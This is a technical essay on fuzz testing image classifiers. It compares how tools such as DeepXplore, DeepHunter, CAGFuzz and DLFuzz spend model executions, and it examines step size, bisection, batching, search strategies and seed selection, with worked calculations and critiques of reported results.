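A fuzzer has to run the model after each step to find out whether the label has changed. If the steps are small, the label usually stays the same, so someone looking for errors spends most of the computing time on images that the model still classifies correctly.

This argument applies to the three tools to different degrees. DeepXplore has a step-size setting, so a tester can choose how small the steps are. DeepHunter picks both an operator and its strength at random, so its steps vary in size. CAGFuzz has no step-size setting, and its developers designed its generator to make changes too small to see.

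No published paper appears to make this criticism of all three tools together, so it is an inference from their designs. *FuzzGAN* (2022) comes close, but it argues that mutation-based test cases usually lack diversity. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) raises the separate concern that tools making small pixel changes may stay near their seeds and leave other valid inputs untested. Both objections are about which failures a fuzzer can find, not how many executions it needs to find each one.

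Xie and colleagues, who developed DeepHunter, write that with a very small mutation "the fuzzer has lower chances of finding failed tests", and Zhang and colleagues, who developed CAGFuzz, make the same point. But they are describing a single mutation. A small change that doesn't change the label may still bring the image closer to a failure, so how much effort is wasted depends on how many of these changes the search needs.

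The handwritten 3 in the earlier DeepHunter example needed fifteen steps. The developers write in *Examples of DeepHunter Fuzz Testing Results* that some intermediate images are too similar for people to tell apart.

### Going straight to the failure

Suppose a model's label changes once an image is 70 grey levels darker than its seed, and every step darkens the image. Reaching the failure takes 7 updates with steps of 10 levels and 70 updates with steps of 1 level. In general, the number of updates is the distance divided by the step size, rounded up.

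The times in the table below are based on the 120 milliseconds that Pei and colleagues reported for one prediction and gradient on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics card. They give this figure while discussing VGG-16, so applying it to all three networks in a DeepXplore run is an assumption. One execution means one prediction and gradient on one network.

| | Steps of 10 levels | Steps of 1 level |
|---|---|---|
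| Updates | 7 | 70 |
| Intermediate inputs | 6 | 69 |
| Executions on three networks | 21 | 210 |
| Time for one failing input | 2.5 seconds | 25.2 seconds |
| Time for 2,000 such seeds | 1.4 hours | 14 hours |

Both searches end with the same image, so the 63 extra updates were wasted. If the label changed at 71 levels instead, steps of 1 would stop at 71 and steps of 10 would stop at 80. Small steps would then have a slight advantage, but the extra 9 levels are unlikely to make the picture unrecognisable. A direct search overshoots by less than one step, but the overshoot could matter with steps of 50, because the search would stop at 100 levels.

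### Steps with no direction

Small steps cost far more when the search doesn't know which way to go. Suppose that a program darkens or brightens an image by *s* levels at random, with equal probability, and always continues from the newest image. If *Xᵢ* is the change at step *i*, the total change after *n* steps is *Sₙ* = *X₁* + … + *Xₙ*. Its average is zero, because darkening and brightening cancel out, but its average square is not:

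$$\mathbb{E}[S_n^2]=\sum_{i}\mathbb{E}[X_i^2]+\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}[X_iX_j]=ns^2$$

Each term in the first sum is *s*². The terms in the second sum are zero because the steps are independent and each averages zero. After *n* steps, the image is therefore typically about *s*√*n* levels from its seed. To get a distance *D* away, it needs roughly:

$$n\approx\left(\frac{D}{s}\right)^2$$

With *D* = 70, the formula gives 49 steps of 10 levels or 4,900 steps of 1 level, so making the steps ten times smaller makes the search a hundred times longer. If brightening by 70 levels also changes the label, the formula gives the exact average. If only darkening does, half of the searches take more than about 2.2 times the number of steps the formula gives, because some brighten the image a long way before darkening it enough.

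DeepHunter makes random changes, but it can discard a mutant and return to an earlier image. If a fuzzer could keep only the mutants that moved closer to the failure, it would need about twice as many executions as the direct search, because half of its attempts would go the wrong way.

| Search | Steps of 10 levels | Steps of 1 level |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the failure | 7 | 70 |
| Random, keeping only mutants that moved closer | About 14 | About 140 |
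| Random, always continuing from the newest mutant | About 49 | About 4,900 |

Good selection therefore matters most when the steps are small. It cuts the search from about 4,900 executions to 140 with steps of 1 level, but only from 49 to 14 with steps of 10. DeepHunter can't measure which mutants moved closer to the failure, so it uses new coverage as a substitute. A mutant might activate a new neuron while moving away from the failure, or move closer without activating one. DeepHunter gets closer to the middle row the more often mutants that add coverage have also moved toward the failure.

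*One Fuzzer, Many Reasoners* (2026) gives an idea of how much the choice of which mutants to extend can matter. It compared a guided choice with a random one, using the same seeds, operators, validity checks and number of model queries. In one test on pictures of simple shapes, the guided search had a failure discovery rate of 12.68 per cent and the random search 1.13 per cent. The guided search also did better in the other eight combinations of dataset and model.

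It combined novelty with four other signals, so the result doesn't show what coverage would achieve alone. The models were also neuro-symbolic, combining a neural network with explicit reasoning, and the gain may differ for ordinary classifiers.

### Failures beyond the allowed change

If a failure lies outside the range the fuzzer allows, taking larger steps or more steps won't reach it. With β set to 0.2, DeepHunter rejects a mutant with many changed pixels if any of them differs from the reference image by 51 or more levels. Darkening a photograph changes nearly every pixel, so DeepHunter can darken a seed by at most 50 levels.

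If the label changes at a brightness shift of 70 levels, DeepHunter can't reach the failure through brightness changes alone, whether it takes steps of 1, 10 or 70. It compares every mutant with the same reference image and rejects any shift of more than 50 levels. This seed would yield no failures, however many mutants DeepHunter ran, unless another operator made the model fail sooner.

In Xie and colleagues' published algorithm, a rotation partway through doesn't reset the limit, because DeepHunter makes the new reference image by rotating the original seed. Any earlier darkening still counts. Their written definition instead uses the mutant produced by the rotation as the reference, and that mutant includes any earlier darkening. Under that definition, a program could darken an image by 40 levels, rotate it, and darken it by another 30, reaching 70 without breaking the rule. The algorithm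 is therefore the better version to follow for limiting total perturbation.

DeepHunter does save some executions as images approach the limit. It gives each image a "mutation potential", which is the total pixel change the limit would permit minus the change already made:

$$\text{potential}(x)=\beta\cdot255\cdot\mathrm{size}(x)-\sum|x-r|$$

Here *r* is the reference image. An image 40 levels darker everywhere has 11/51, or 22 per cent, of its seed's potential, so DeepHunter plans fewer mutations for it. This is sensible if the failure lies at 70 levels and the program can't reach it. If the failure lies at 45, the same rule gives fewer mutations to the image closest to failing.

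The sequential baseline in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* moves an out-of-range mutant back into the allowed region and then runs the model on it. In the brightness example, it could run the model on the same 50-level image repeatedly. DeepHunter rejects mutants using only pixel arithmetic, but its printed algorithm has a smaller flaw. If every attempt to mutate an image fails the validity check, the program returns the image unchanged, then runs the model to test its label before checking whether the image has changed, even though the label is already known.

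### DeepXplore's times at different step sizes

Pei and colleagues measured how long DeepXplore took to find its first disagreement at each of five step sizes. The times are in seconds, averaged over ten runs.

| Data | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.1 | *s* = 1 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 9.3 | 4.78 | 1.7 | 1.06 | 6.66 |
| MNIST | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Driving | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
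| PDF files | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Android apps | 7.65 | 7.65 | 7.65 | 7.65 | 7.65 |

The ImageNet results fit the argument best. The smallest steps took almost nine times as long as steps of 10. But steps of 100 took more than six times as long as steps of 10, probably because they overshot or pushed images towards solid black or white. A tester who chose the largest available steps to save time would lose most of the time that steps of 10 save.

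The ImageNet times don't fit this arithmetic. At 120 milliseconds per network, 1.06 seconds is enough for about three updates to the image using all three networks. If those updates moved the image 30 levels, steps of 0.01 should have needed about 3,000 updates and 18 minutes, but they took 9.3 seconds, enough for about 26 updates. The different graphics card in this experiment's laptop can't explain a gap of this size. Either the smallest steps succeeded on images that were already very close to a disagreement, or the program didn't change pixels by the stated amounts.

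At the usual step size of 10, three updates would produce only two intermediate inputs before the ImageNet networks disagreed, so the tuned version of DeepXplore probably wasted little computation on small steps for these networks.

On MNIST, by contrast, the smallest steps were the fastest. This result is less certain than it looks, because two MNIST times that should match differ. In a separate test of λ1, Pei and colleagues report 0.25 seconds with λ1 at its usual value of 1. The step size should have been 10, since they say they used their standard settings unless they specified otherwise. The step-size table gives 0.62 seconds for those settings. The two ImageNet times are much closer, at 1.26 and 1.06 seconds.

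The pixel scale might explain part of the MNIST pattern, but Pei and colleagues don't state it. If the program stored pixels as values from 0 to 1, steps of 1, 10 and 100 would all saturate the image in one update, which would fit their almost identical times. A step of 0.01 would equal 2.55 grey levels, which is small but not unreasonably so.

Step size made almost no difference for the driving networks. Pei and colleagues list it as not applicable for the Android dataset, where an app's features are either present or absent.

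### When the models are almost the same

The distance to a disagreement can matter more than the step size. Pei and colleagues trained a LeNet-1 network on the MNIST digits and made variants that differed slightly in training data, training time or the number of filters per layer. A filter is a small pattern detector that the network applies across the image. They ran DeepXplore on each variant paired with the original, using 100 seeds, and counted the updates before the first disagreement.

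| What differed | Size of the difference | Average updates |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 1 | None found within 1,000 |
| | 100 | 616.1 |
| | 1,000 | 503.7 |
| | 10,000 | 256.9 |
| Training epochs | 5 | 453.8 |
| | 10 | 433.9 |
| | 20 | 348.7 |
| | 40 | 210.0 |
| Filters per layer | 1 | 69.6 |
| | 2 | 53.9 |
| | 3 | 33.1 |
| | 4 | 18.7 |

With two networks, 616 updates require about 1,232 executions and produce 615 intermediate inputs, while 18.7 updates require only about 37 executions. Small steps do waste executions on the most similar pairs of networks, so someone comparing a model with a lightly retrained version should expect this.

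But larger steps could make this search worse. Suppose the first network changes its answer from 7 to 1 when the image is 71 levels darker, and the second makes the same mistake at 74. The networks disagree only on the images that are 71, 72 or 73 levels darker. Steps of 1 reach the first of these after 71 updates. Steps of 10 go from 70, where both networks answer 7, to 80, where both answer 1, so DeepXplore misses the disagreement and continues searching.

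The next update may brighten the image by 10 levels and return it to 70. The search could then alternate between the two images until it reaches its limit. This is one way large steps can cause the oscillation that Pei and colleagues warn about. Across many seeds, steps of 10 would land in a gap of 3 levels only about 30 per cent of the time.

A fuzzer that compares one model's prediction with the seed's label doesn't have this problem, because it would report the first network's mistake at 80 levels. Small steps are therefore easier to justify when the fuzzer needs two similar models to give different predictions than when it needs only one model to be wrong.

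### Which intermediate inputs survive

An intermediate input isn't wasted if the fuzzer or the tester can use it for something else. The tools differ in what they save.

| Tool | Intermediate inputs kept | Intermediate inputs discarded |
|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | None. Each one serves only as the starting point for the next update | All of them, including the record of which neurons they activated |
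| DeepHunter (2018) | All the passing mutants in a batch, if the batch raises coverage | The whole batch if it doesn't, and any image the program failed to change |
| CAGFuzz | Mutants that are among the five most similar to their parent and activate more neurons than it does | The five least similar, before the model runs on them, and any of the others that don't raise coverage |

The criticism of small steps applies most strongly to DeepXplore, because it discards every image before the final one. If a search reaches its iteration limit without finding a disagreement between the networks, the tester gets nothing from it. DeepXplore could save the images that activate new neurons without running the networks again, but it doesn't.

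CAGFuzz instead wastes computation before it runs the model under test. It generates mutants and extracts their VGG-19 features, then discards half of the mutants without running the model on them.

The criticism that small steps waste executions applies least to DeepHunter, because a passing mutant can become the parent of a failing one. This doesn't always work. In one experiment, Xie and colleagues fuzzed ResNet-20 for up to 24 hours with each of six coverage criteria. Five of the runs produced between 6,100 and 7,900 distinct failing inputs, but the run with neuron coverage produced none.

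After 24 batches, the run guided by neuron coverage had stopped reaching new neurons. DeepHunter then discarded every new batch and kept applying single mutations to the old ones. Xie and colleagues explain that one mutation within their conservative limits rarely caused an error. Without new intermediate inputs to build on, the fuzzer couldn't accumulate changes. This result comes from only one network, but it is good evidence that banning intermediate inputs would be a mistake.

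Intermediate inputs can also reveal errors in other models. Xie and colleagues took mutants that a fully trained network classified correctly and ran them on two versions from earlier in its training. All three versions had classified the seeds correctly. For LeNet-5, with boundary coverage guiding the fuzzer, the least-trained version got 88.4 per cent of the mutants right and the middle version got 96.9 per cent. For ResNet-20, with *k*-multisection coverage, the figures were 81.7 and 87.2 per cent.

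Images that seemed useless when DeepHunter tested the final network therefore exposed many failures in the earlier ones. Such images help a team that expects to retrain its model and wants to check each new version, but not someone who will test a single model once.

Intermediate inputs also add coverage, which is a reason to take small steps only if coverage is useful. Keeping these inputs as parents leaves fewer executions for the original seeds, and a fuzzer can extend a few chains for so long that it rarely mutates images with easier failures nearby. Vekariya and colleagues found that 64.61 per cent of seeds led to at least one failure with DeepHunter's selection strategy, but only 6.99 per cent did with TensorFuzz's, which favours recent mutants.

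The oracle's trustworthiness depends on the total perturbation, which DeepHunter checks directly. Once a mutant has passed this check, the number of steps it took makes no difference. This weakens the final defence of small steps, which is that they make the oracle more trustworthy because each picture looks much like the last.

### Small perturbations without low yield

A search can be short even when the total perturbation is small. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) combines DeepXplore's gradients with some techniques from ordinary fuzzers. It tests one network and reports a failure when the network labels a mutant differently from the original image.

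DLFuzz calculates a gradient to raise the model's confidence in four rival labels, lower it in the current label, and increase the outputs of ten chosen neurons. By default, it reuses that gradient for three iterations, while DeepXplore calculates a new one at every update. The printed algorithm adds the same change to the same image each time, which would normally produce three identical mutants. The text describes repeated changes, so a reimplementation should apply each change to the newest image.

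The tool keeps an intermediate input as a new seed if it raises neuron coverage enough and stays very close to the original, so it can explore several routes from one image and find more than one failure. DeepXplore moves to the next seed as soon as it finds a failure.

Guo and colleagues compared the tools on three MNIST networks and three ImageNet networks, with 20 images for each network. DLFuzz found 338.59 per cent more failing inputs on average, and its perturbations were 89.82 per cent smaller. The researchers looked at all 366 of its failing images and found none whose content had changed. The average time per failing input was lower on five of the six networks:

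| Network | DeepXplore | DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1 | 0.71 seconds | 0.56 seconds |
| LeNet-4 | 0.71 seconds | 0.63 seconds |
| LeNet-5 | 0.71 seconds | 0.59 seconds |
| VGG-16 | 10.47 seconds | 3.45 seconds |
| VGG-19 | 10.47 seconds | 3.66 seconds |
| ResNet-50 | 10.47 seconds | 16.70 seconds |

These results suggest that a fuzzer can find failures quickly without making large changes. They don't show that small steps are better, because DLFuzz also differs from DeepXplore in other ways. It runs one network instead of three, has a different oracle, and uses each gradient several times.

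Comparing the number of failures also favours DLFuzz, because DeepXplore can save at most one image per seed in a single pass, or 20 for each network. DLFuzz's 366 failures came from 120 seeds, about three per seed, and some may be slight variations on the same mistake.

DeepXplore's ImageNet time is also suspicious. In 2017, Pei and colleagues reported 1.06 seconds to the first disagreement on a laptop with the same model of graphics card, a tenth of the time in this comparison. Their figure is the time to a first result and the one here is an average over all results, but a tenfold difference still suggests that DeepXplore may not have been running at its best settings. If the 2017 figure were used instead, DLFuzz would be slower than DeepXplore on all three ImageNet networks.

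Guo and colleagues attribute the slow ResNet-50 result to the time their tool spent choosing target neurons from more than 94,000. A comparison that counts only executions would miss this time, as well as the time spent measuring coverage. Vekariya and colleagues found that fuzzing took an average of 2 days, 4 hours and 29 minutes with *k*-multisection coverage, but about 128 minutes with latent space class dispersion, which tracks how widely the network's internal summaries of each class are spread.

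A fuzzer measures coverage on the mutants that pass, so a criterion that is slow to compute adds time to every intermediate input. Larger steps then save more time, but a faster criterion might save even more. It is worth timing the model runs and the coverage measurement separately before changing the step size.

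## Ways to reach a misclassification with fewer executions

A tester can find failing inputs in fewer runs by changing how far each step goes, what each step alters, or which seeds the fuzzer uses. Making each run faster doesn't reduce the number of runs, but it can save more time than a better search.

### Bisection

Some operators have a single strength setting, such as the number of levels by which they darken an image. For these, the fuzzer can use bisection instead of increasing the strength in small steps. It tests the strongest change it allows and, if that fails, keeps halving the gap between a setting that passes and one that fails.

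Suppose, as before, that the label changes once an image is 70 levels darker than its seed, and that the fuzzer allows up to 128 levels:

| Execution | Levels darker | Model's answer | Smallest failing change lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | Wrong | 1 and 128 |
| 2 | 64 | Right | 65 and 128 |
| 3 | 96 | Wrong | 65 and 96 |
| 4 | 80 | Wrong | 65 and 80 |
| 5 | 72 | Wrong | 65 and 72 |
| 6 | 68 | Right | 69 and 72 |
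| 7 | 70 | Wrong | 69 and 70 |
| 8 | 69 | Right | Exactly 70 |

Bisection finds the exact failure point in eight executions, one to test the limit and seven to halve the interval, while steps of 1 level take 70. In general, bisection needs 1 + log₂(*L*/*r*) executions, rounded up, where *L* is the limit and *r* is the precision the tester wants. Steps of 10 levels reach this failure in seven executions, so bisection saves nothing over them here.

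Bisection saves far more executions on seeds that never fail. Suppose 20 out of 100 seeds fail at 70 levels and the other 80 stay correct up to 128. Bisection rejects each of those 80 after one execution and needs 240 executions for all 100 seeds. Steps of 10 need 1,180, and steps of 1 need 11,640.

A tester who would accept any failure could stop after the first execution, but an image 128 levels darker may be unrecognisable. The remaining executions bring the image closer to its seed, and by the fifth it is 2 levels past the point of failure.

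Bisection assumes that the label changes only once between the seed and the limit. If the model were wrong between 70 and 90 levels but right again at 128, bisection would reject the seed and miss the failure. Testing every 16 levels first would catch the failure at 80, and four halvings would then find the exact level where it begins, for nine executions in all. This could still miss a narrower range, such as the three-level disagreement between two nearly identical networks in the earlier example.

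Bisection can also shorten a chain of random pixel changes. The fuzzer blends the failing mutant with its seed and bisects on the proportions of the blend. If the chain includes a rotation, the fuzzer should blend the mutant with DeepHunter's rotated reference image instead of the seed, because blending an upright digit with a tilted one produces an image of two overlapping digits.

### Steps scaled to the permitted range

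Some tests allow certain pixels to change more than others, so no single step size suits the whole image. The June 2026 fuzzer in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* gives each pixel its own step:

$$\text{step}_d = s\,(u_d-l_d)$$

Here *l_d* and *u_d* are the lowest and highest values allowed for pixel *d*, and *s* is a fraction the tester sets. With *s* = 0.1, a pixel that may move 50 levels either way takes steps of 10, and one that may move 5 levels either way takes steps of 1. A simpler version uses the average range for every pixel. If half the pixels had the first limit and half had the second, every pixel would take steps of 5.5 levels, which is too large for the tightly limited pixels and small for the others.

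The printed algorithm also lengthens the steps when it returns to a seed. It replaces *s* with 1 − (1 − *s*)^(*n*+1), where *n* is the number of times it has already selected the seed, so 0.1 becomes 0.19 on the first return and about 0.27 on the second. The listing overwrites *s* each time, which would compound the growth, so a reimplementation should calculate each new value from the original *s*.

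The fuzzer applies one of three operators to a whole batch of images:

| Operator | Chance of selection | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 50% | Starts from a random point within one step of the image, then makes one or more updates that raise the model's error |
| Random | 30% | Adds noise with a standard deviation of half a step |
| Boundary | 20% | Moves each pixel half a step up or down at random |

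Despite its name, the boundary operator is as likely to move a pixel away from its limit as towards it, because its half-step is random. After applying any of the three operators, the program sets every out-of-range pixel to the nearest value permitted for the original seed.

The fuzzer's developers varied *s* on two image sets and counted the failures:

| Images and type of step | *s* = 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
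|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, same for all pixels | 52,111 | 61,195 | 60,578 | 59,476 | 56,990 | 47,887 |
| CIFAR-100, set for each pixel | 56,311 | 59,522 | 59,951 | 56,748 | 47,166 | 46,741 |
| TinyImageNet, same for all pixels | 16,066 | 17,354 | 22,728 | 21,907 | 22,553 | 20,232 |
| TinyImageNet, set for each pixel | 20,442 | 23,905 | 23,296 | 21,324 | 18,957 | 19,838 |

The smallest and largest steps both did worse than those in between, but a fiftyfold difference in the starting step size changed the count by at most about 41 per cent. The lengthening rule probably hides some of the effect, because a setting of 0.01 grows to nearly 0.1 by a seed's tenth selection.

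### Running mutants in batches

The same fuzzer puts one mutant from each of up to 199 seeds through the network in a single pass. This makes each execution much quicker but doesn't reduce the number of executions. The developers compared it with their own version that runs one mutant at a time.

| Images | Mutants per second, one at a time → batched | Failures, one at a time → batched |
|---|---|---|
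| Traffic signs | 79.6 → 417.9 | 19,229 → 75,208 |
| CIFAR-100 | 15.2 → 524.0 | 14,562 → 61,527 |
| TinyImageNet | 10.9 → 430.7 | 16,890 → 25,274 |

The batched figures are for steps set separately for each pixel. The developers credit most of the gain to batching and only a little to the step sizes.

The failure counts should be treated with more caution than the speeds. Each batched run lasted 60 seconds per network, so a rate of 417.9 mutants per second would produce about 75,200 mutants across the three traffic-sign networks, almost exactly the number of reported failures. The same calculation for the other two image sets suggests that about 98 per cent of mutants failed.

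The likely reason is that the program returns failing images to the pool and gives a failure ten times the weight of a gain in coverage. It then spends most of the run mutating images that the model already gets wrong. DeepHunter removes failing inputs from its pool to avoid this.

The reported time to the first failure is also doubtful. The one-at-a-time version took between 60.12 and 60.18 seconds on all three image sets, although its speed varied sevenfold. The program probably recorded failures only when each seed's 60-second limit ran out.

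Larger batches also leave less time for each seed. In five runs at each size, batches of 10 found more failures per seed than batches of 50, which found more than batches of 99 or 100.

Batching can make testing every darkness level faster than bisection, which has to wait for each result before choosing the next test. On CIFAR-100, batches of about 100 ran 34 times as many mutants per second as running them one at a time. At that rate, a tester could run all 128 darkness levels in about the time of four single runs, half the time bisection needs. Testing every level also avoids bisection's assumption that the label changes only once. Bisection is still better when the model is so large that a few images fill the graphics card, or when a web service charges for each query.

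### Choosing the region and the operator

DeepHunter chooses its operators at random, so many executions go to changes that achieve nothing. *DeepSmartFuzzer* (Demir, Eniser and Sen, 2020) instead uses Monte Carlo tree search, which gives more trials to mutations that have worked well while still trying those it has tried less often.

The program divides the image into a 3 × 3 grid. A move consists of picking a region and then changing its contrast, brightness or blur, and the reward is the increase in coverage. The search scores each possible choice as follows:

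$$v+e\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here *v* is the choice's average reward, *n* is how often the search has tried it, *N* is how often the search has reached this point, and *e* controls how much the search explores. Suppose that after 20 visits, darkening the centre has an average reward of 0.5 from 16 trials, and blurring a corner has 0.3 from 4 trials. With *e* = 0.5, darkening the centre scores about 0.72 and blurring the corner about 0.73. The search blurs the corner next, because four trials are not enough to rule it out.

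Demir and colleagues allow 25 trials at each of eight levels of the tree, which produces up to 200 mutated versions of each starting batch. They keep only the best version, so each new image in the test set can take 200 executions. On a CIFAR-10 network, about 1,000 such images raised *k*-multisection coverage by 1.38 percentage points. A reimplementation of DeepHunter raised it by 0.98 points with a similar number of images.

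According to the abstract, the comparison used a fixed amount of time, but the researchers extended the two-hour limit for their own tool in this test and several others. DeepHunter finished this test without an extension. On LeNet-1, no tool raised neuron coverage, and without any reward the tree search is close to random.

All these results measure coverage, so they don't show whether tree search finds a misclassification with fewer executions. It might do so with a different reward, such as how much the model's confidence in the seed's label falls.

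*Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) uses an evolutionary algorithm to choose the place, type and strength of each change. In its example, an image has three regions and a candidate is the list (1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0, 2, 3, 4). The first three numbers select regions one and three, the next three choose an operator for each region, and the last three set its strength. The search can therefore go from a weak change to a strong one in a single execution, without intermediate inputs.

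The algorithm tries to raise *k*-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage together, and keeps candidates that no other candidate beats on all three. Li and colleagues argue that these goals conflict because a neuron's output for one image cannot be both inside and outside its training range, but a test set can contain images of both kinds. Two of the goals also overlap, since boundary coverage counts outputs above and below the training range, and strong activation coverage counts only those above it.

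The abstract reports coverage gains of about 12 per cent on VGG-16 and 40 per cent on the LeNet networks. However, evolving a population of 50 candidates over 40 generations would take 2,000 executions, so evolutionary search suits seeds on which simpler searches have already failed.

### Using the model's scores and gradients

Most fuzzers check only whether the label has changed. But a classifier also gives each label a score, and the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score among the other labels shows how close the image is to being misclassified.

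Suppose the correct label leads by 7.0 points on the seed and by 6.0 after the fuzzer darkens the image by 10 levels. If the lead keeps falling at that rate, it will reach zero at 70 levels, so the fuzzer can test 70 next. That takes three executions, including the seed. If the lead had grown, the fuzzer would try brightening the image. Real scores seldom follow a straight line, but each new result improves the estimate.

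The batch fuzzer defines a failure by this same gap but does not use the gap's size to choose seeds. An image that almost failed gets no priority over one the model classifies easily, unless it also raised coverage.

Gradients show how much each pixel affects the score and require one extra backward pass through the network. Without access to gradients, a tester could darken each region of a 3 × 3 grid in turn and see which change lowers the lead most. This takes nine executions before the search begins, so it saves executions only if the fuzzer then makes many changes to the same image.

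A fuzzer can also use explainable AI methods, which estimate how much each part of an input contributed to the model's answer, and concentrate its changes on the parts that contributed most. Vekariya and colleagues cite a 2025 example from the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*, a fuzzer called XMutant. However, people often rely on the same parts to recognize the input. If the explanation highlights the stroke that closes the top of a 9, erasing that stroke will change the model's answer, but this isn't a misclassification because the image no longer shows a 9.

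### Generating failing images directly

A trained generator can produce a test image in one pass, without a chain of mutants. *FuzzGAN* argues that mutated images drift away from the kind of images the network was built for, so it generates images without seeds. Its generator learns what each class looks like and creates new examples, and its training also rewards neuron coverage.

Generating images directly removes the intermediate inputs but still wastes executions, because the model classifies many of the generated images correctly. If one image in 100 fails, each failure takes 100 executions on average, more than the 70 that steps of 1 level need in the brightness example. The oracle is also weaker, because a mutant inherits its label from a real image, while a generated image has only the label that the tester requested. If the tester requests a 4 and the generator draws one that looks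 like a 9, the model's reasonable answer of 9 counts as a failure.

*AdapFuzzer* (Dan, Admodisastro and colleagues, 2026) keeps the seeds and trains a generator to produce the change. For a seed *x*, the generator outputs a pattern *G(x)*, and the mutant is *x* + *G(x)*. The generator is trained against the model under test, which CAGFuzz's generator never uses. Training balances lowering the model's confidence, making the mutant look real, and keeping the change small.

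The printed formula for the first aim has a sign the wrong way round. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

$$\max\big(0,\;C(x)-C(x+G(x))+\kappa\big)$$

*C* is the model's confidence in its original answer, and *κ* is the smallest acceptable drop. If *κ* is 0.5 and a mutant lowers confidence from 0.9 to 0.2, the loss is 1.2. An unchanged image has a loss of only 0.5, so training would favour mutants that don't fool the model. Swapping the two *C* terms gives the successful mutant a loss of 0, which matches the written description.

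Dan and colleagues report that AdapFuzzer found more failing inputs than DeepXplore, TensorFuzz, DeepHunter or FGSM on five of six networks. On LeNet-5, it averaged 50.1, compared with 30.4 for the best rival. On VGG-16, however, AdapFuzzer found 20.5 and DeepHunter 165.4, although Dan and colleagues claim a general advantage. The tables omit the number of executions, so they don't show how many failing inputs each method found per execution.

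A generator also has to save enough time to make up for its training. If training takes *T* seconds, a mutation search takes *m* seconds per failing input, and the trained generator takes *g* seconds per failing input, the generator makes up for its training time after *T*/(*m* − *g*) failing inputs.

The table assumes that one execution takes 0.12 seconds and that every seed fails at 70 levels. It also assumes that generating and testing an image takes 0.125 seconds and that one in four of these images fails, so *g* is 0.5 seconds.

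| Mutation search | Time per failing input | Break-even after 1 hour of training | Break-even after 10 hours of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps of 1 level | 8.4 seconds | 456 | 4,557 |
| Bisection | 0.96 seconds | 7,827 | 78,261 |
| Steps of 10 levels | 0.84 seconds | 10,589 | 105,883 |

A generator can save a lot of time compared with a badly tuned fuzzer, but little or none compared with a well-tuned one. If only one generated image in ten were misclassified, each misclassification would take 1.25 seconds to find, and the generator would never catch up with bisection or steps of 10.

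AdapFuzzer's generator learns the weaknesses of one model, so a team that retrains the model may have to train the generator again. CAGFuzz can reuse one trained generator for every model that uses the same kind of images.

### Spreading executions over the seeds

A fuzzer can also waste executions by returning to the same few seeds. TensorFuzz, which Odena and Goodfellow introduced in 2018, adds noise to images and looks for numerical errors and for disagreements between a network and its compressed version. It picks each parent from six images: the five newest in the queue and one drawn at random from the whole queue. About five in six parents are therefore recent images, most of which descend from the same seeds.

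Vekariya and colleagues measured the effect in the most detailed comparison of fuzzer settings so far. They combined three selection strategies with seven coverage criteria on four image sets, MNIST, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CIFAR-100, and ran each of the 84 configurations for 15,000 iterations. They used every test image that the model classified correctly, rather than a small sample.

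The proposed strategy, Equalized Sampling, takes the next seed from the queue and skips any seed the fuzzer has already used more than 100 times.

| Strategy | Seeds that led to at least one failure, on average |
|---|---|
| Equalized Sampling | 77.58% |
| DeepHunter | 64.61% |
| TensorFuzz | 6.99% |

Equalized Sampling's advantage over DeepHunter varies by dataset. On GTSRB, it used 83.10 per cent of the seeds and DeepHunter used 65.00 per cent, but on SVHN the figures were 48.82 and 48.10 per cent. Vekariya and colleagues suggest that many SVHN seeds fail to trigger new coverage. A simpler explanation is that SVHN has 24,166 seeds. If each iteration picks one seed, as in the printed algorithm, 15,000 iterations can reach at most 62 per cent of them.

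Going through the queue in order seems to spread the work across seeds more than the cap of 100 uses does, and any fuzzer can do it without extra computation. The cap probably has little effect, since about 150 seeds could still take up the whole run under it, and setting it anywhere between 50 and 250 changed seed use by only about 1 percentage point.

These percentages measure how widely the failures are spread across seeds, not how many executions each failure took. A seed with one failure counts the same as a seed with a hundred, and a seed that the fuzzer mutated many times without success counts as unused.

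AdapFuzzer instead tries to choose varied seeds before the run starts. It draws 20 random candidates, adds the one least like the seeds it has already chosen, and repeats this until it has 100 seeds. Comparing the images takes nearly 2,000 runs of a separate network.

The benefit varies by fuzzer and model. With the better of two similarity measures, the number of failing inputs that TensorFuzz found on LeNet-4 rose from 311.9 to 541.2, while the number DeepHunter found on ResNet-50 fell from 87.4 to 87.1. Dan and colleagues write that their seeds produced 13 times as many failing inputs on average, but no entry in their table shows as much as a fivefold increase.

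### What retraining gained from wider seed use

Vekariya and colleagues also retrained each model on the failures found with one coverage criterion and tested it on failures found with the others. Average accuracy on these images rose from 2.82 to 80.36 per cent. The gain was smallest on SVHN, at 61.51 percentage points, and largest on MNIST, at 86.78.

Accuracy on the original test images fell by 0.37 points on average. The largest fall was 2.35 points according to the introduction, but 3.1 according to the results section. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose by more than 3.6 points.

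The original models should have scored zero on images they had supposedly misclassified, but they got 7.12 per cent of the SVHN images right. Some failures may have disappeared when the program saved the images, possibly because of rounding.

The test is also not fully independent of the retraining data. The fuzzer made all the mutants from test images, and on CIFAR-100 Equalized Sampling used up to 99.40 per cent of the available seeds, so the mutants for training and testing must share most of their seeds. The original test set has the same problem, since the model was retrained on altered copies of many of the images in it. This overlap could hide some loss of accuracy.

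The choice of seeds still made a difference. On CIFAR-100, retraining raised accuracy on the failures by 84.05 points with Equalized Sampling and 77.40 with DeepHunter's strategy, but only 23.95 with TensorFuzz's. Retraining on TensorFuzz's failures also lowered the model's accuracy on the original images by 42.77 points. Vekariya and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on mutants of a few seeds. DeepHunter did slightly better than Equalized Sampling on SVHN, so using a wider range of seeds doesn't always help.

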